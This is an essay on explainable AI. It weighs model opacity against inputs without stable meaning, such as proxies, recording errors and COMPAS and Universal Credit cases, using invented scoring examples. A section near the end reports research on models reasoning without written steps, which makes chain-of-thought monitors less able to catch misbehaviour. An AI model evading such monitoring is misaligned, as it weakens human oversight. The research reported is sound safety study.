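# When explanations of AI decisions fail because the inputs have no stable meaning

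## What an explanation of an AI decision says and what it takes for granted

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model gave a particular output in a particular case. It is usually a short list of the model's inputs, with some indication of how much each one counted. Developers use such lists to find faults in a model, auditors use them to check it for unfairness, and people who got a bad result use them to appeal or to do better next time. US law has long required lenders to provide something similar. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the notices that creditors must send to rejected applicants. These notices give specific reasons, in practice no more than four, such as "length of employment" or "unable to verify income".

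A list like this informs its reader only if the phrases on it refer to something definite, and many model inputs do not. Researchers disagree about whether unclear inputs and stand-in variables limit explanation more than the more familiar obstacle of model opacity, which is people's inability to follow how a complex model gets from inputs to output.

### Features, targets and constructs

A model, in machine learning, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Training tunes those numbers on past cases with known outcomes until the formula's outputs come close to the outcomes. The variables that go into the formula, such as a person's age or the number of appointments missed, are its input features. The recorded quantity that the model learns to predict is the target variable. (Researchers also speak of features inside a neural network, meaning patterns of activity that they read as representing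 something. Those are internal features, and they raise problems of their own.)

Hardt and Recht (2021) argue in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that features "are not handed down from first principles" but constructed by people using assumptions and judgment. Much work in machine learning nonetheless treats them as given. Hardt and Recht borrow measurement theory's distinction between a construct, which is what one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, and an operationalization, which is the procedure that turns it into recorded numbers. For example, a maths exam is one way to operationalize the construct of mathematical ability. Temperature is also a construct, but thermometers measure it so dependably that hardly anyone thinks about the measurement. Hardt and Recht note that organisations collect much of their data about people ad hoc, without clear principles of measurement.

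The target a model predicts is also an operationalization. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of COMPAS, a score used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of recidivism, or returning to crime. The COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. But some people commit crimes without being arrested, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing.

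A proxy is a variable that someone uses in place of another that is missing, expensive to collect or forbidden. Income often serves as a proxy for socioeconomic status, which also includes wealth, education and occupation. Even income has to be operationalized, and Jacobs and Wallach describe a case where this went wrong. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported that a claimant who received a £1,000 paycheck on 30 March and another on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits. An explanation that gave "monthly income of £2,000" as the reason would have matched the system's calculation, even though the claimant earned £1,000 a month.

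### One explanation in full

The following example is invented. A city agency has more applicants than places on a training programme, so it uses a model to estimate who would drop out. The target is whether a past participant's file shows them leaving early. The model has two features:

score = 0.2 + 0.5 × (missed appointments) + 0.3 × (caseworker left a comment)

The comment feature is 1 if the file holds a comment and 0 if it does not. Applicants have missed 1 appointment on average, and 40% of files hold a comment, so the comment feature averages 0.4. The average score is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.82. The agency refuses anyone who scores above 1.6. One applicant has missed 3 appointments and has a comment on file, which gives a score of 0.2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = 2.0.

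In a linear score like this one, a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the average:

- missed appointments: 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0
- caseworker left a comment: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18

The contributions add up to 1.18, exactly the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that, when features are independent, the formula is a special case of Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The applicant's refusal letter would list missed appointments as the main reason and the comment as a minor one.

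### Three questions about the same two numbers

The explanation is fully faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can still miss the computations that led to the output. Faithfulness is hard to check for a large model, but here it can be checked by hand. Replacing the applicant's 3 with the average of 1 lowers the score by exactly 1.0, and replacing the comment's 1 with 0.4 lowers it by 0.18. A feature that the model ignores would get zero, which is why Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, recommend this kind of attribution for people refused a loan.

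Hospital records give reason to doubt that "missed appointments" means the same for everyone. In *Identifying barriers to outpatient appointment attendance in patient groups at risk*, Sung, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 patients, or their relatives, after a London hospital trust had recorded the patients as not attending a first appointment. Eight had not known about the appointment. One patient joined a video call and waited in the virtual lobby, but no one came. Another patient's appointment was moved from the 9th to the 31st of March. The patient arranged to take the new date off work, but on the 10th received a letter of discharge for not attending. A staff member pointed out that the call centre closes at weekends, so a patient who falls ill before a weekend clinic cannot cancel and is recorded as a non-attender.

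The sample is small and comes from groups with high rates of recorded non-attendance, so it shows that such things happen but not how often. In an older British survey, *Reasons for and consequences of missed appointments in general practice*, 24 of the 81 patients who answered the question said they had tried very hard to cancel. That figure is rough, because fewer than a third of the patients approached returned a valid questionnaire, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. In the invented agency, the contribution of a 3 is 1.0 whether it stands for three mornings in bed or for two cancellations by the agency and a letter that never arrived.

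Even if the agency cleaned up its files, so that every missed appointment was one the applicant knew about and could have kept, the weight of 0.5 would still reflect only a pattern in past cases, not necessarily a cause of dropping out. Missing appointments may make people fall behind and give up. Or night shifts could cause both the missed appointments and the dropping out, in which case text-message reminders would raise attendance without changing the drop-out rate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot settle this kind of question. Accuracy tests compare predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither shows how the phenomenon itself works, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from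 trying the reminders. Oh and Jin are concerned with scientific discovery, and an applicant who only wants to contest a refusal may need less than that, but an agency that wants to reduce dropping out does need this evidence.

Conversely, an input can have a stable meaning even when the pattern a model has learned from it doesn't hold generally. Age in years means much the same in every file, but a model may have learned a link between age and dropping out that held for only one year's intake.

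### Three kinds of explanation, one vocabulary

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to an output, like the 1.0 and the 0.18 above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines it narrowly as splitting one prediction into contributions per feature, and distinguishes these from causal effects because most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference. If the agency compared the applicant with people it had admitted, and those people had missed 0.5 appointments on average, the contribution of missed appointments would rise from 1.0 to 1.25 with no change to the model or the file. According to Barocas and colleagues, guidance on US credit rules first published in 1985 lets a lender measure an applicant's shortfall against all applicants or only against those who passed by a small margin. Complex models have no simple weights to read off, so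 attribution software runs the model on many altered versions of the case and estimates the contributions from the results.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. With two missed appointments instead of three, the applicant would have scored 1.5 and got a place. Without the comment, the score would have been 1.7, still too high. Such an explanation looks like advice. Barocas and colleagues examine the assumptions behind that advice, above all that a change in a feature's value corresponds to something a person can do. A borrower who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, which may count against her. And if the agency itself cancelled the third appointment recorded as missed, the applicant could not have done anything differently.

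Some models are designed to be simple enough to read in full. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter, describes a scorecard for predicting re-arrest that uses three features (age at release, number of prior arrests, and whether any was for a misdemeanor) and is about as accurate as the commercial tools. The invented formula is also simple in this way. Such a model needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it, but the formula's reader must still know what the agency counts as a missed appointment.

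All of these explanations refer to features by name. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe the problems this caused when they built explanations for child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The model was linear, with more than 400 features that people had chosen by hand and labelled in ordinary language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust still came from the features, not from the model's details or the type of explanation. Some labels were awkward ("role of child is sibling is FALSE"), and some features seemed to have nothing to do with risk. This is good evidence that a simple model does not guarantee a clear explanation, but it does not show how the screeners would have fared with a complex one.

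### Stable meaning and how it fails

A feature has stable meaning when the same value stands for the same state of affairs across people, recorders, places and times. (Whether the values also measure the construct they are named after is a matter of construct validity, for which psychologists have developed tests.) Stable meaning can fail in several ways:

- Recorders differ. One caseworker comments on every file and another only when something worries her, so a 1 from her is a warning and a 1 from her colleague is routine.
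- Groups differ. Men overstate their height on dating sites more often than women, and by more, according to research that Jacobs and Wallach cite, so the same entry points to different true heights.
- Recording rules change. An agency begins to count late arrivals as missed appointments, and the numbers go up although everyone behaves as before.
- One code covers several situations. Suren and Baskiran (2026), in *Follow-up attendance and documented reasons for non-attendance*, looked at 302 young psychiatric patients who had missed their last follow-up: 23 had stayed away because they were better and 12 because the treatment was not working well enough, while for 111 the files gave no reason.
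- Missing values pass for data. The screeners in the study by Zytek and colleagues saw "parents missing date of birth" listed as something that significantly lowered a child's risk, which one of them could not imagine was protective.

A feature can fail in any of these ways and still have a clear name. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a validated scale on which readers rate how understandable a feature is. "Missed appointments" would probably score high on it. Serum creatinine, a blood measurement, would puzzle most lay readers, but laboratories determine it by set procedures, and its values are likely to be far more comparable between people than counts of missed appointments.

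### What "more limited by" requires

A model's complexity and the unclear meaning of its inputs have no common unit, so comparing the number of parameters in a network with the number of ambiguous codes in a database can't show which limits explanation more. Testing this requires removing one obstacle while holding the other fixed, then seeing what the explanation achieves.

Suppose the agency had a large neural network and messy files. It could replace the network with a two-line formula and leave the files alone, or keep the network and correct the files. In each case, it would test how well the explanations helped applicants and staff predict the next decision, notice an error, or find a step that would get an applicant admitted. If correcting the files helped more with a task, unclear inputs were the greater limit, at least for that task. The ranking might well reverse for another. It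 may also be that neither change helps much alone but the two together help a great deal. Then there is no good answer to which limit is greater, and the agency would discover this only by testing both changes together as well.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments that come close to the half of this test concerned with opacity. Its 3,800 participants saw models that computed the same function and differed only in the number of features and whether the workings were visible. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. They were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped, and visible workings made participants worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. Whether seeing the workings helped therefore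 depended heavily on what people needed the explanation for.

For the inputs, the closest evidence comes from a small study by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They trained the same type of model twice on each of two datasets, one on customers leaving a telephone company and one on signs of smoking. One version used the five most informative features, and the other used the five that readers found most understandable from a slightly longer list of informative ones. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 75.35% against 75.25% for the telephone data, with an equally small gap for smoking. When readers saw the explanations side by side, they preferred the understandable version with an estimated probability of 64.5% for the telephone data and about 71.5% for smoking. When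 they rated explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the versions differed by about 1 point and 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. With about 60 participants in each arm, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The preference suggests that models can use better-understood inputs without giving up much, which is a reason not to treat such inputs as a luxury. But the study recorded only which explanation readers felt they understood, without testing their understanding. It also replaced some features with others, such as a liver enzyme with body weight. An experiment on the agency's problem would instead keep "missed appointments" in the model and vary how reliably the number reflects appointments that people chose to miss.

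## The view that the model's complexity is the main obstacle

Many computer scientists and philosophers would not expect cleaner files to help much as long as a large neural network made the decisions. Even if the agency checked every recorded absence, applicants would still not learn why they were refused, because nobody can follow how the network uses the number.

### What opacity means

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) defined this kind of obstacle for computer simulations years before neural networks came into wide use. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. Most simulations are opaque in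 this stronger sense because they run too many calculations too fast for any group of people to reproduce. Humphreys adds that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to replace the long computation. People who want to replace a neural network with a short formula hope to remove its opacity in much the same way.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies the idea of opacity to large language models. Neither their users nor their engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time, and it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards. Schliesser compares this with air crashes, where investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to find the fault. Language models have no equivalent of the recorder, so organisations that build them into their procedures learn less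 from failures.

Opacity also has causes other than complexity. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three causes of opacity: companies and governments keep models secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning combines so many variables so intricately that even specialists lose track. Disclosure would reduce secrecy and education would teach people to read code, but neither would make a large network easy to follow. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) extends the list to eight, including the loss of knowledge when the last programmers of an old language retire.

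Inference opacity means not knowing why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. It is also different from training opacity, which means not knowing how training produced the model's parameters. A decision tree, which is a nested set of if-then questions, can have inference opacity without training opacity. Nobody could take in a tree with a million branches, but a clerk could still recompute the number at any one branch by counting cases in the training data. A neural network usually has both. Training adjusts its parameters a little after each small batch of cases, so the result depends on the order of the cases, and two copies of a network trained on the same files can end up relying on different cases.

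The example also suggests that models are hard to read more because of their size than because of difficult mathematics. A decision tree with five branches is nonlinear but easy to read.

### Clear inputs and unexplained outputs

Image and language models are among the hardest to explain, even though their inputs are clear. An image model receives a grid of pixels, each recording the brightness of a colour at one point, and few features have a more stable meaning. A language model receives text that any literate person can read. If unclear inputs were the main obstacle, these models should be among the easiest to explain.

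Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention the case of a watermark on an X-ray. A radiologist can see both the watermark and the lungs, but cannot tell from the image alone whether the model used the watermark to predict disease.

One objection is that a pixel has a stable meaning only as a measurement of light. No single pixel stands for a lung or a tumour, and an explanation that gave the 40,312th pixel a contribution of 0.02 would be precise but useless. So perhaps these inputs lack the sort of meaning that an explanation needs. Those who blame complexity can accept this and argue that it supports their view, because the model computes its own features from the pixels and the decision depends on those features.

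Mann and colleagues call this "foreign representation" and describe two versions of it. A network may learn a pattern that matches the human concept of a tree but spread it over many of its units, in which case only the format is foreign and researchers can try to translate it. Or the content itself may be foreign. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference although the model's output changes, suggest that some networks respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Mann and colleagues propose coining new words for such patterns, or settling for approximations where no intelligible concept fits. (Sparse autoencoders are one current tool for finding and naming internal features.)

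Suppose the agency's network combined missed appointments, month of application and distance from the office into one internal quantity that nobody has a word for. A refusal letter that listed how much each of the three inputs contributed would mention only things the applicant understands, but it would leave out the quantity that decided the case.

Mann and colleagues extend this reasoning to link uncertainty, Emily Sullivan's term for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. They think it follows from complexity and foreign representation together, so they don't list it as a separate source of opacity. That inference seems hasty, because the agency's two-feature formula is neither complex nor foreign, and its user still can't tell whether missing appointments causes people to drop out.

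### Explanations that do not track the model

Attribution software is supposed to make up for a model's complexity by reporting which inputs mattered. If its reports are unfaithful to the model, clear feature names do not help and may do harm by making a false account easy to understand.

The best-known early evidence of this comes from image models and their saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the pixels an attribution method rates as important. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. They also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised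 more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on correct labels.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same saliency maps with random weights as with trained ones. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Randomizing the top layers scrambled which pixels its map showed as counting for or against the output, but the outline of a bird remained visible, and a person judging by eye could have taken the map for a sound explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures looked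 strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

Later work indicates that the failures found in 2018 were limited to particular methods, which developers can avoid. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, among the methods tested on images, all those that leave the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same check to HiT, an image model designed to be interpretable, and finds that its maps also changed a great deal. However, passing the check shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and such a map can still be misleading.

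Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general limit for methods with two properties. First, the contributions add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline, as 1.0 and 0.18 added up to 1.18 for the refused applicant. Second, when features do not interact, each gets the contribution it would have had on its own. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the widely used software based on Shapley values, both have these properties.

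A small invented case shows what goes wrong. Two models each add a certain amount to an applicant's score for missed appointments:

| Missed appointments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by model A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Added by model B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose an applicant has missed three appointments and the baseline is someone who has missed one. In both models, the feature contributes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. One fewer missed appointment would have lowered the applicant's score by 0.5 under model A but raised it by 0.5 under model B, so the models imply opposite advice even though the attribution is the same.

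Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who must decide between two accounts of a model, for example whether its output rises or falls with a feature. They score the user's rule by how often it is right for the worst-case model of each kind. Tossing a coin scores 50% on both, and always answering "rises" scores 100% and 0%, so each totals 100%. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on such an attribution can total more than 100%, so none is guaranteed to beat guessing.

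This is a worst-case guarantee, and the networks people train may behave better than the worst possible ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is a point in favour of simple models. Users can still investigate a complex model by deciding exactly what they want to know and then running it many times on altered inputs. A user who wonders about the watermark, for example, can remove it and see whether the prediction changes. This weakens the case against complexity somewhat, because it answers a definite question without anyone following the network's steps, although it requires permission to run the model.

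*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, how to rank features that rise and fall together. It shows that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete (free of ties) all at once. If the agency also recorded the number of warning letters sent, that number would closely track missed appointments. One network might rely on the letters and another, equally accurate, on the appointments. A faithful ranking would then reverse between the two networks, so a fixed ranking would be wrong about one of them. Averaging over many models gives a stable answer, but only by ranking the two features as tied. The overlap between the inputs causes this problem. Even a two-line formula could switch from one feature to the other when the agency retrained it on next year's files, so the result applies to simple models too.

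### Errors that a closed model hides

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, concludes that decisions with serious consequences should use models that people can read, because an explanation simpler than the model it describes must leave something out or get something wrong. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) cites research on several datasets in which simple models, using age and counts of past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as complex ones. This research addresses the usual worry that readable models are less accurate. A judge could memorise some of these simple models and work out the score without a calculator.

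Rudin and colleagues also argue that bad inputs go unnoticed in closed models. COMPAS, the recidivism score, uses up to 137 variables from a questionnaire, and with that much manual entry some values will be wrong or missing. They point to documented cases of people who received incorrect scores because of errors in their criminal histories and could not get the scores corrected after the decision. In data from Broward County, Florida, they found many people with long criminal histories and low scores. They could not tell whether someone had entered the data wrongly, the software had miscalculated, or the formula was meant to give those scores. Anyone with the formula and the recorded answers could have recomputed the scores.

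Secrecy also misleads people who study the model from outside. The COMPAS documentation describes a score that changes linearly with age, but Rudin and colleagues found a curve when they plotted the lowest scores at each age. The news organisation ProPublica had assumed a particular form for the effect of age when it reported that Black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for criminal history. Rudin and colleagues say this assumption was wrong and the conclusion therefore invalid. They acknowledge that their own reconstruction also rests on assumptions, and only the designers of COMPAS could verify it.

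On this account, opening the model is how people find bad inputs in the first place. A defendant who sees only a score of 8 has no reason to suspect the entry for prior arrests. (Reporters who examined a welfare-fraud model used by the city of Rotterdam likewise needed the model itself to see what its inputs did.)

The COMPAS case is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. According to the COMPAS documentation, the score is a weighted sum of age variables and several subscales, which is far simpler than a neural network. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but defendants would still have up to 137 entries to check. If the court gave them a copy of the entries, they could check them without the formula, though they would not know which errors had affected the score.

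### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

For a while, chain of thought seemed to offer a way around the opacity of language models. Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read those steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far this helps with oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system when it misbehaves. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing down any working, according to an account of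 the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when the underlying network predicts text better, and that some changes to the architecture also help. They call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write.

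These findings are probably the best evidence that opacity is growing even where the inputs are clear. A well-posed mathematics problem is about as clear as an input can be, and models are becoming able to solve such problems without writing out readable steps. But a model that can do without written steps may still write useful ones in ordinary use. Monitoring a model for misbehaviour also requires something different from explaining to an applicant why they were refused.

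### Simple models that explain badly

The main objection to blaming complexity is that simple models also give unhelpful explanations. The child-welfare screeners had a linear model and were confused mostly by its features. Rudin and colleagues themselves mention that wrong data has distorted scores even where the scoring system could be inspected. One such error led to the release of someone who committed a murder while on bail.

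Defenders of this view reply that such cases reveal a second problem but do not show that it is the larger one. They accept that a readable formula cannot repair a false record, but argue that errors are much easier to find in a simple model, so people are worse off with a complex model than with a simple one that uses the same bad inputs.

This is a fair reply, but the same standard applies to the evidence that complexity is the main obstacle. The image and language models show that clear inputs are not enough for an explanation, but they do not show which obstacle is greater when an agency decides from case files. For these decisions, the argument for simple models may even weaken the view it is meant to support. If a short formula predicts just as well, the agency can remove the complexity by switching models, but the faults in its files will remain.

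## The view that the meaning of the inputs is the main obstacle

Even if the agency publishes a formula that anyone can recompute by hand, the refused applicant doesn't know what counts as a missed appointment. Several writers locate the difficulty in how the inputs are defined, before the model calculates anything, or in the gap between the model's numbers and what they are supposed to represent. Some ask why a rule should hold, others ask who decided what to count, and others ask whether anyone can attach a meaning to what a model has learned.

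### Rules that people can read but not account for

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two complaints that critics of automated decisions tend to merge. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complicated and entangled that nobody can work through them in practice. It is nonintuitive if people can see which statistical pattern it relies on but can't think of a sensible reason for the pattern. For example, one employer's data showed that workers who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. This rule is simple, but it isn't clear why it holds.

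Selbst and Barocas also describe an old US credit-scoring system that gave applicants points for time at their current address:

| Time at address | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | 39 again |

They use the table to illustrate complexity, because the points fall, rise and jump. But a rejected applicant could easily memorise it and still have no idea why two years at an address is worse than two months. The table is equally consistent with two explanations. The lender's past borrowers may really have repaid less reliably after two years at an address than after two months. Or clerks may have typed a zero whenever they didn't know the moving date, so that "under 6 months" included many long-settled people.

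People usually fill this gap with intuition. In a well-known case, researchers found that an image model trained to tell wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background. People know that snow is not part of a wolf, and can guess that the wolves were photographed in colder places. But the story would have been just as convincing if the huskies had been the ones in the snow, and Selbst and Barocas admit that, while writing, they disagreed about which animal it was until they looked it up.

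Intuition also can't always tell people whether a relationship makes sense. Doctors will suspect a mistake if a hospital model links asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, but they may have no idea what to think if it links skin cancer to a lower risk. Allowing only causal relationships would not solve this, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to record which target they chose for the model, what data they collected, which features they considered, and which options they rejected and why. They imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and disproportionately rejects Black applicants. When asked why the data are relevant to creditworthiness, the engineer can only point to a statistical relationship. But the records might show that her team also tested the model without the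 data and found a wider racial gap. That would be a reason to use the data, even though nobody can explain their link to default. Selbst and Barocas concede that neither intuition nor records will help people make sense of some models.

The legal paper *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) similarly argues that technical complexity is less of a barrier to useful disclosure than people claim, because outsiders can examine a system's objectives and training data without understanding everything about how it works.

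This argument is about the link between a feature and an outcome, and it assumes that the feature's meaning is clear. Selbst and Barocas mention features without a ready meaning in a footnote and set them aside, on the grounds that experts usually design the inputs to credit models by hand. That seems hasty, since people also designed the income measure for Universal Credit, and it still counted two months' pay as one month's income. Their remedy would still help here, because one could look for the mistake in a record of how developers defined "monthly income".

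### Deciding what to count

The sociologists Michel Callon and John Law argued in 2005 that counting depends on first judging what belongs in the count. Suppose someone has to count the cups in a building. The canteen serves espresso in small glasses, and some of the cups hold soup at lunchtime. Whether these count depends on what the number is for. Often one person writes the definition and others do the counting, and they may include things the writer never had in mind. They still report a single number, and any calculation that uses it depends on their choices.

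An insurer that wants to count "fraudulent behaviour" faces a much harder version of this problem. Its developers need a proxy, and they will probably pick one that is available, cheap and easy to compute with. Labels for training data raise the same difficulty. Radiologists disagree with one another about X-rays, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. If developers merge these readings into one label per image, the model learns as if the experts had agreed, and it may then score well on accuracy tests that use the same labels.

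On this view, an explanation should say what the developers wanted to know, what they measured instead, and who chose that proxy. The agency would tell applicants that it counts an appointment as missed whenever no clerk has marked it as attended, even if the agency cancelled it. An applicant could dispute this rule without knowing statistics.

Legal theorists also distinguish the cause of a decision from its justification. A judge might explain a murder conviction by saying that his wife has left him, his breakfast was bad and he is tired of listening to defendants. This may accurately describe what caused the verdict, but it doesn't justify it. Only legally valid reasons could do that, and without them an appeal court would overturn the conviction. Similarly, the contribution of 1.0 from missed appointments describes what produced the refusal. Whether the agency may refuse people on that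 ground depends on its rules, which no attribution can supply. Causes still matter when they reveal bias in a judge or a model.

This is a good argument for disclosing proxies, but it doesn't show that disclosure is enough. If the agency used a large network, the applicant could learn from a full list of its proxies which ones might have counted against her, but not which ones did. She might spend her whole appeal on missed appointments that had barely affected the decision.

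### What "semantic opacity" refers to

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, object to calling some types of model opaque regardless of who uses them and for what. A biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree as opaque as a neural network, because neither reveals the mechanism. They distinguish three forms of opacity:

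- **Access opacity:** people cannot get at, or cannot follow, the parts of a system that they need in order to explain, predict or control its behaviour.
- **Link opacity:** a model used in science conveys too little about what matters for explaining, predicting or controlling the phenomenon, such as its causes, mechanisms or laws.
- **Semantic opacity:** the format in which a system stores and handles information internally "prevents stakeholders from giving a meaning to the information learned from data".

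People may fail to find a meaning because the learned model has no clear interpretation, because they cannot understand the one it has, or because that interpretation is inadequate for the context. The problem can affect what the model has learned or the inferences it performs. A rule-based system stores statements that have definite meanings in a formal language, whereas a neural network's parameters are the values that made its prediction errors small.

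The definition is therefore about the learned model, not its inputs. Facchini and Termine class unintelligible training data as access opacity, for instance when developers have converted the data into a format nobody can read or convert back. So "missed appointments" is not a standard example of semantic opacity, although a misleading reading of its weight might be. If staff take the weight of 0.5 to measure the effect of skipping appointments, they have an interpretation, but it is inadequate for deciding whom to refuse.

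This view can draw on Facchini and Termine's claim that none of the three forms is necessary or sufficient for another. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, illustrate this with an engineer who monitors a machine for signs of failure. A model might apply a simple linear rule to internal quantities that correspond to nothing the engineer knows. Or it might track temperature, thermal stress and wear, all of which she understands, but connect them through a dense network that she can't follow. De Felice and colleagues conclude that a simple mechanism is enough only if the inputs already match the concepts people reason with. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives a similar warning about decision trees. Anyone can trace a tree's path to a decision, but if the tree can't express the phenomenon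 in meaningful terms, the explanation will be forced.

De Felice and colleagues propose training models to predict using concepts that people have labelled. They explicitly assume that the meaning of each concept stays the same over time. This assumption is reasonable for thermal stress, but it fails when an agency starts to count late arrivals as missed appointments. The model would then learn two different concepts under one name from the agency's labels.

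*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022), a conference abstract by a Cambridge doctoral student, uses "semantic opacity" for a different problem. Some models look for patterns without being given a target, and scientists then have to translate the output into scientific concepts. Semantic opacity arises when this translation depends on theoretical assumptions about the subject the model is supposed to help scientists understand. For example, a program might sort patients into five groups. Doctors may need a theory of disease to say which disease each group has, but they hoped to get that theory from the groups. Better records of the inputs would not remove this circularity.

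### The argument in steps

None of these writers argues outright that unclear inputs are the main obstacle to explanation. Zytek and colleagues come closest. They worked with users in five fields, including the child-welfare screeners, and conclude that models are "only as interpretable as their features". The argument that these writers' work suggests can be put as follows:

1. An explanation of a decision is worded in the names of the model's features.
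2. A name informs its reader only if its meaning is fixed.
3. For many social and clinical variables, the meaning is not fixed.
4. So an explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail to inform.

Premise 1 holds for attributions, for counterfactuals and for formulas that people read directly. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) presents a system in which a language model explains predictions made from tables of data. In one study, the researchers left out inputs without meaningful names, namely anonymised codes and the numerical encodings of titles, because no faithful explanation in words could refer to them.

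A readable name may not have a fixed meaning, which matters for premise 2. Zytek and colleagues give the example of "test grade over time", which could be the slope of a student's grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average. If a student scores 50, 80 and 65, the slope of the best-fitting line is 7.5 points per test, which looks like steady progress, but the average is 65, so the gap is zero. A teacher who reads that "test grade over time" raised the student's predicted result can't tell which measure the model used. Researchers have paid little attention to such details. Of the 106 papers Zytek and colleagues reviewed that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered even a brief definition or a way to measure interpretability. Seven of those 30 defined interpretable features simply as ones that people had chosen or designed, or ones similar to them.

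Premise 3 is an empirical claim, supported by Jacobs and Wallach's work on measurement and by the case of the patients who were recorded as non-attenders although they had never heard of the appointment. But even if many clinical variables have no stable meaning, this may not be true of most. Age and laboratory results, for example, are usually much better defined.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest. It tells us that explanations can fail in this way, not how often they do. To reach the stronger view that unclear inputs are the main obstacle, one needs a further premise:

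5. In decisions about people, this failure does more harm to explanation than the difficulty of following the model.

None of these works tests premise 5.

### Which premises the rivals would deny

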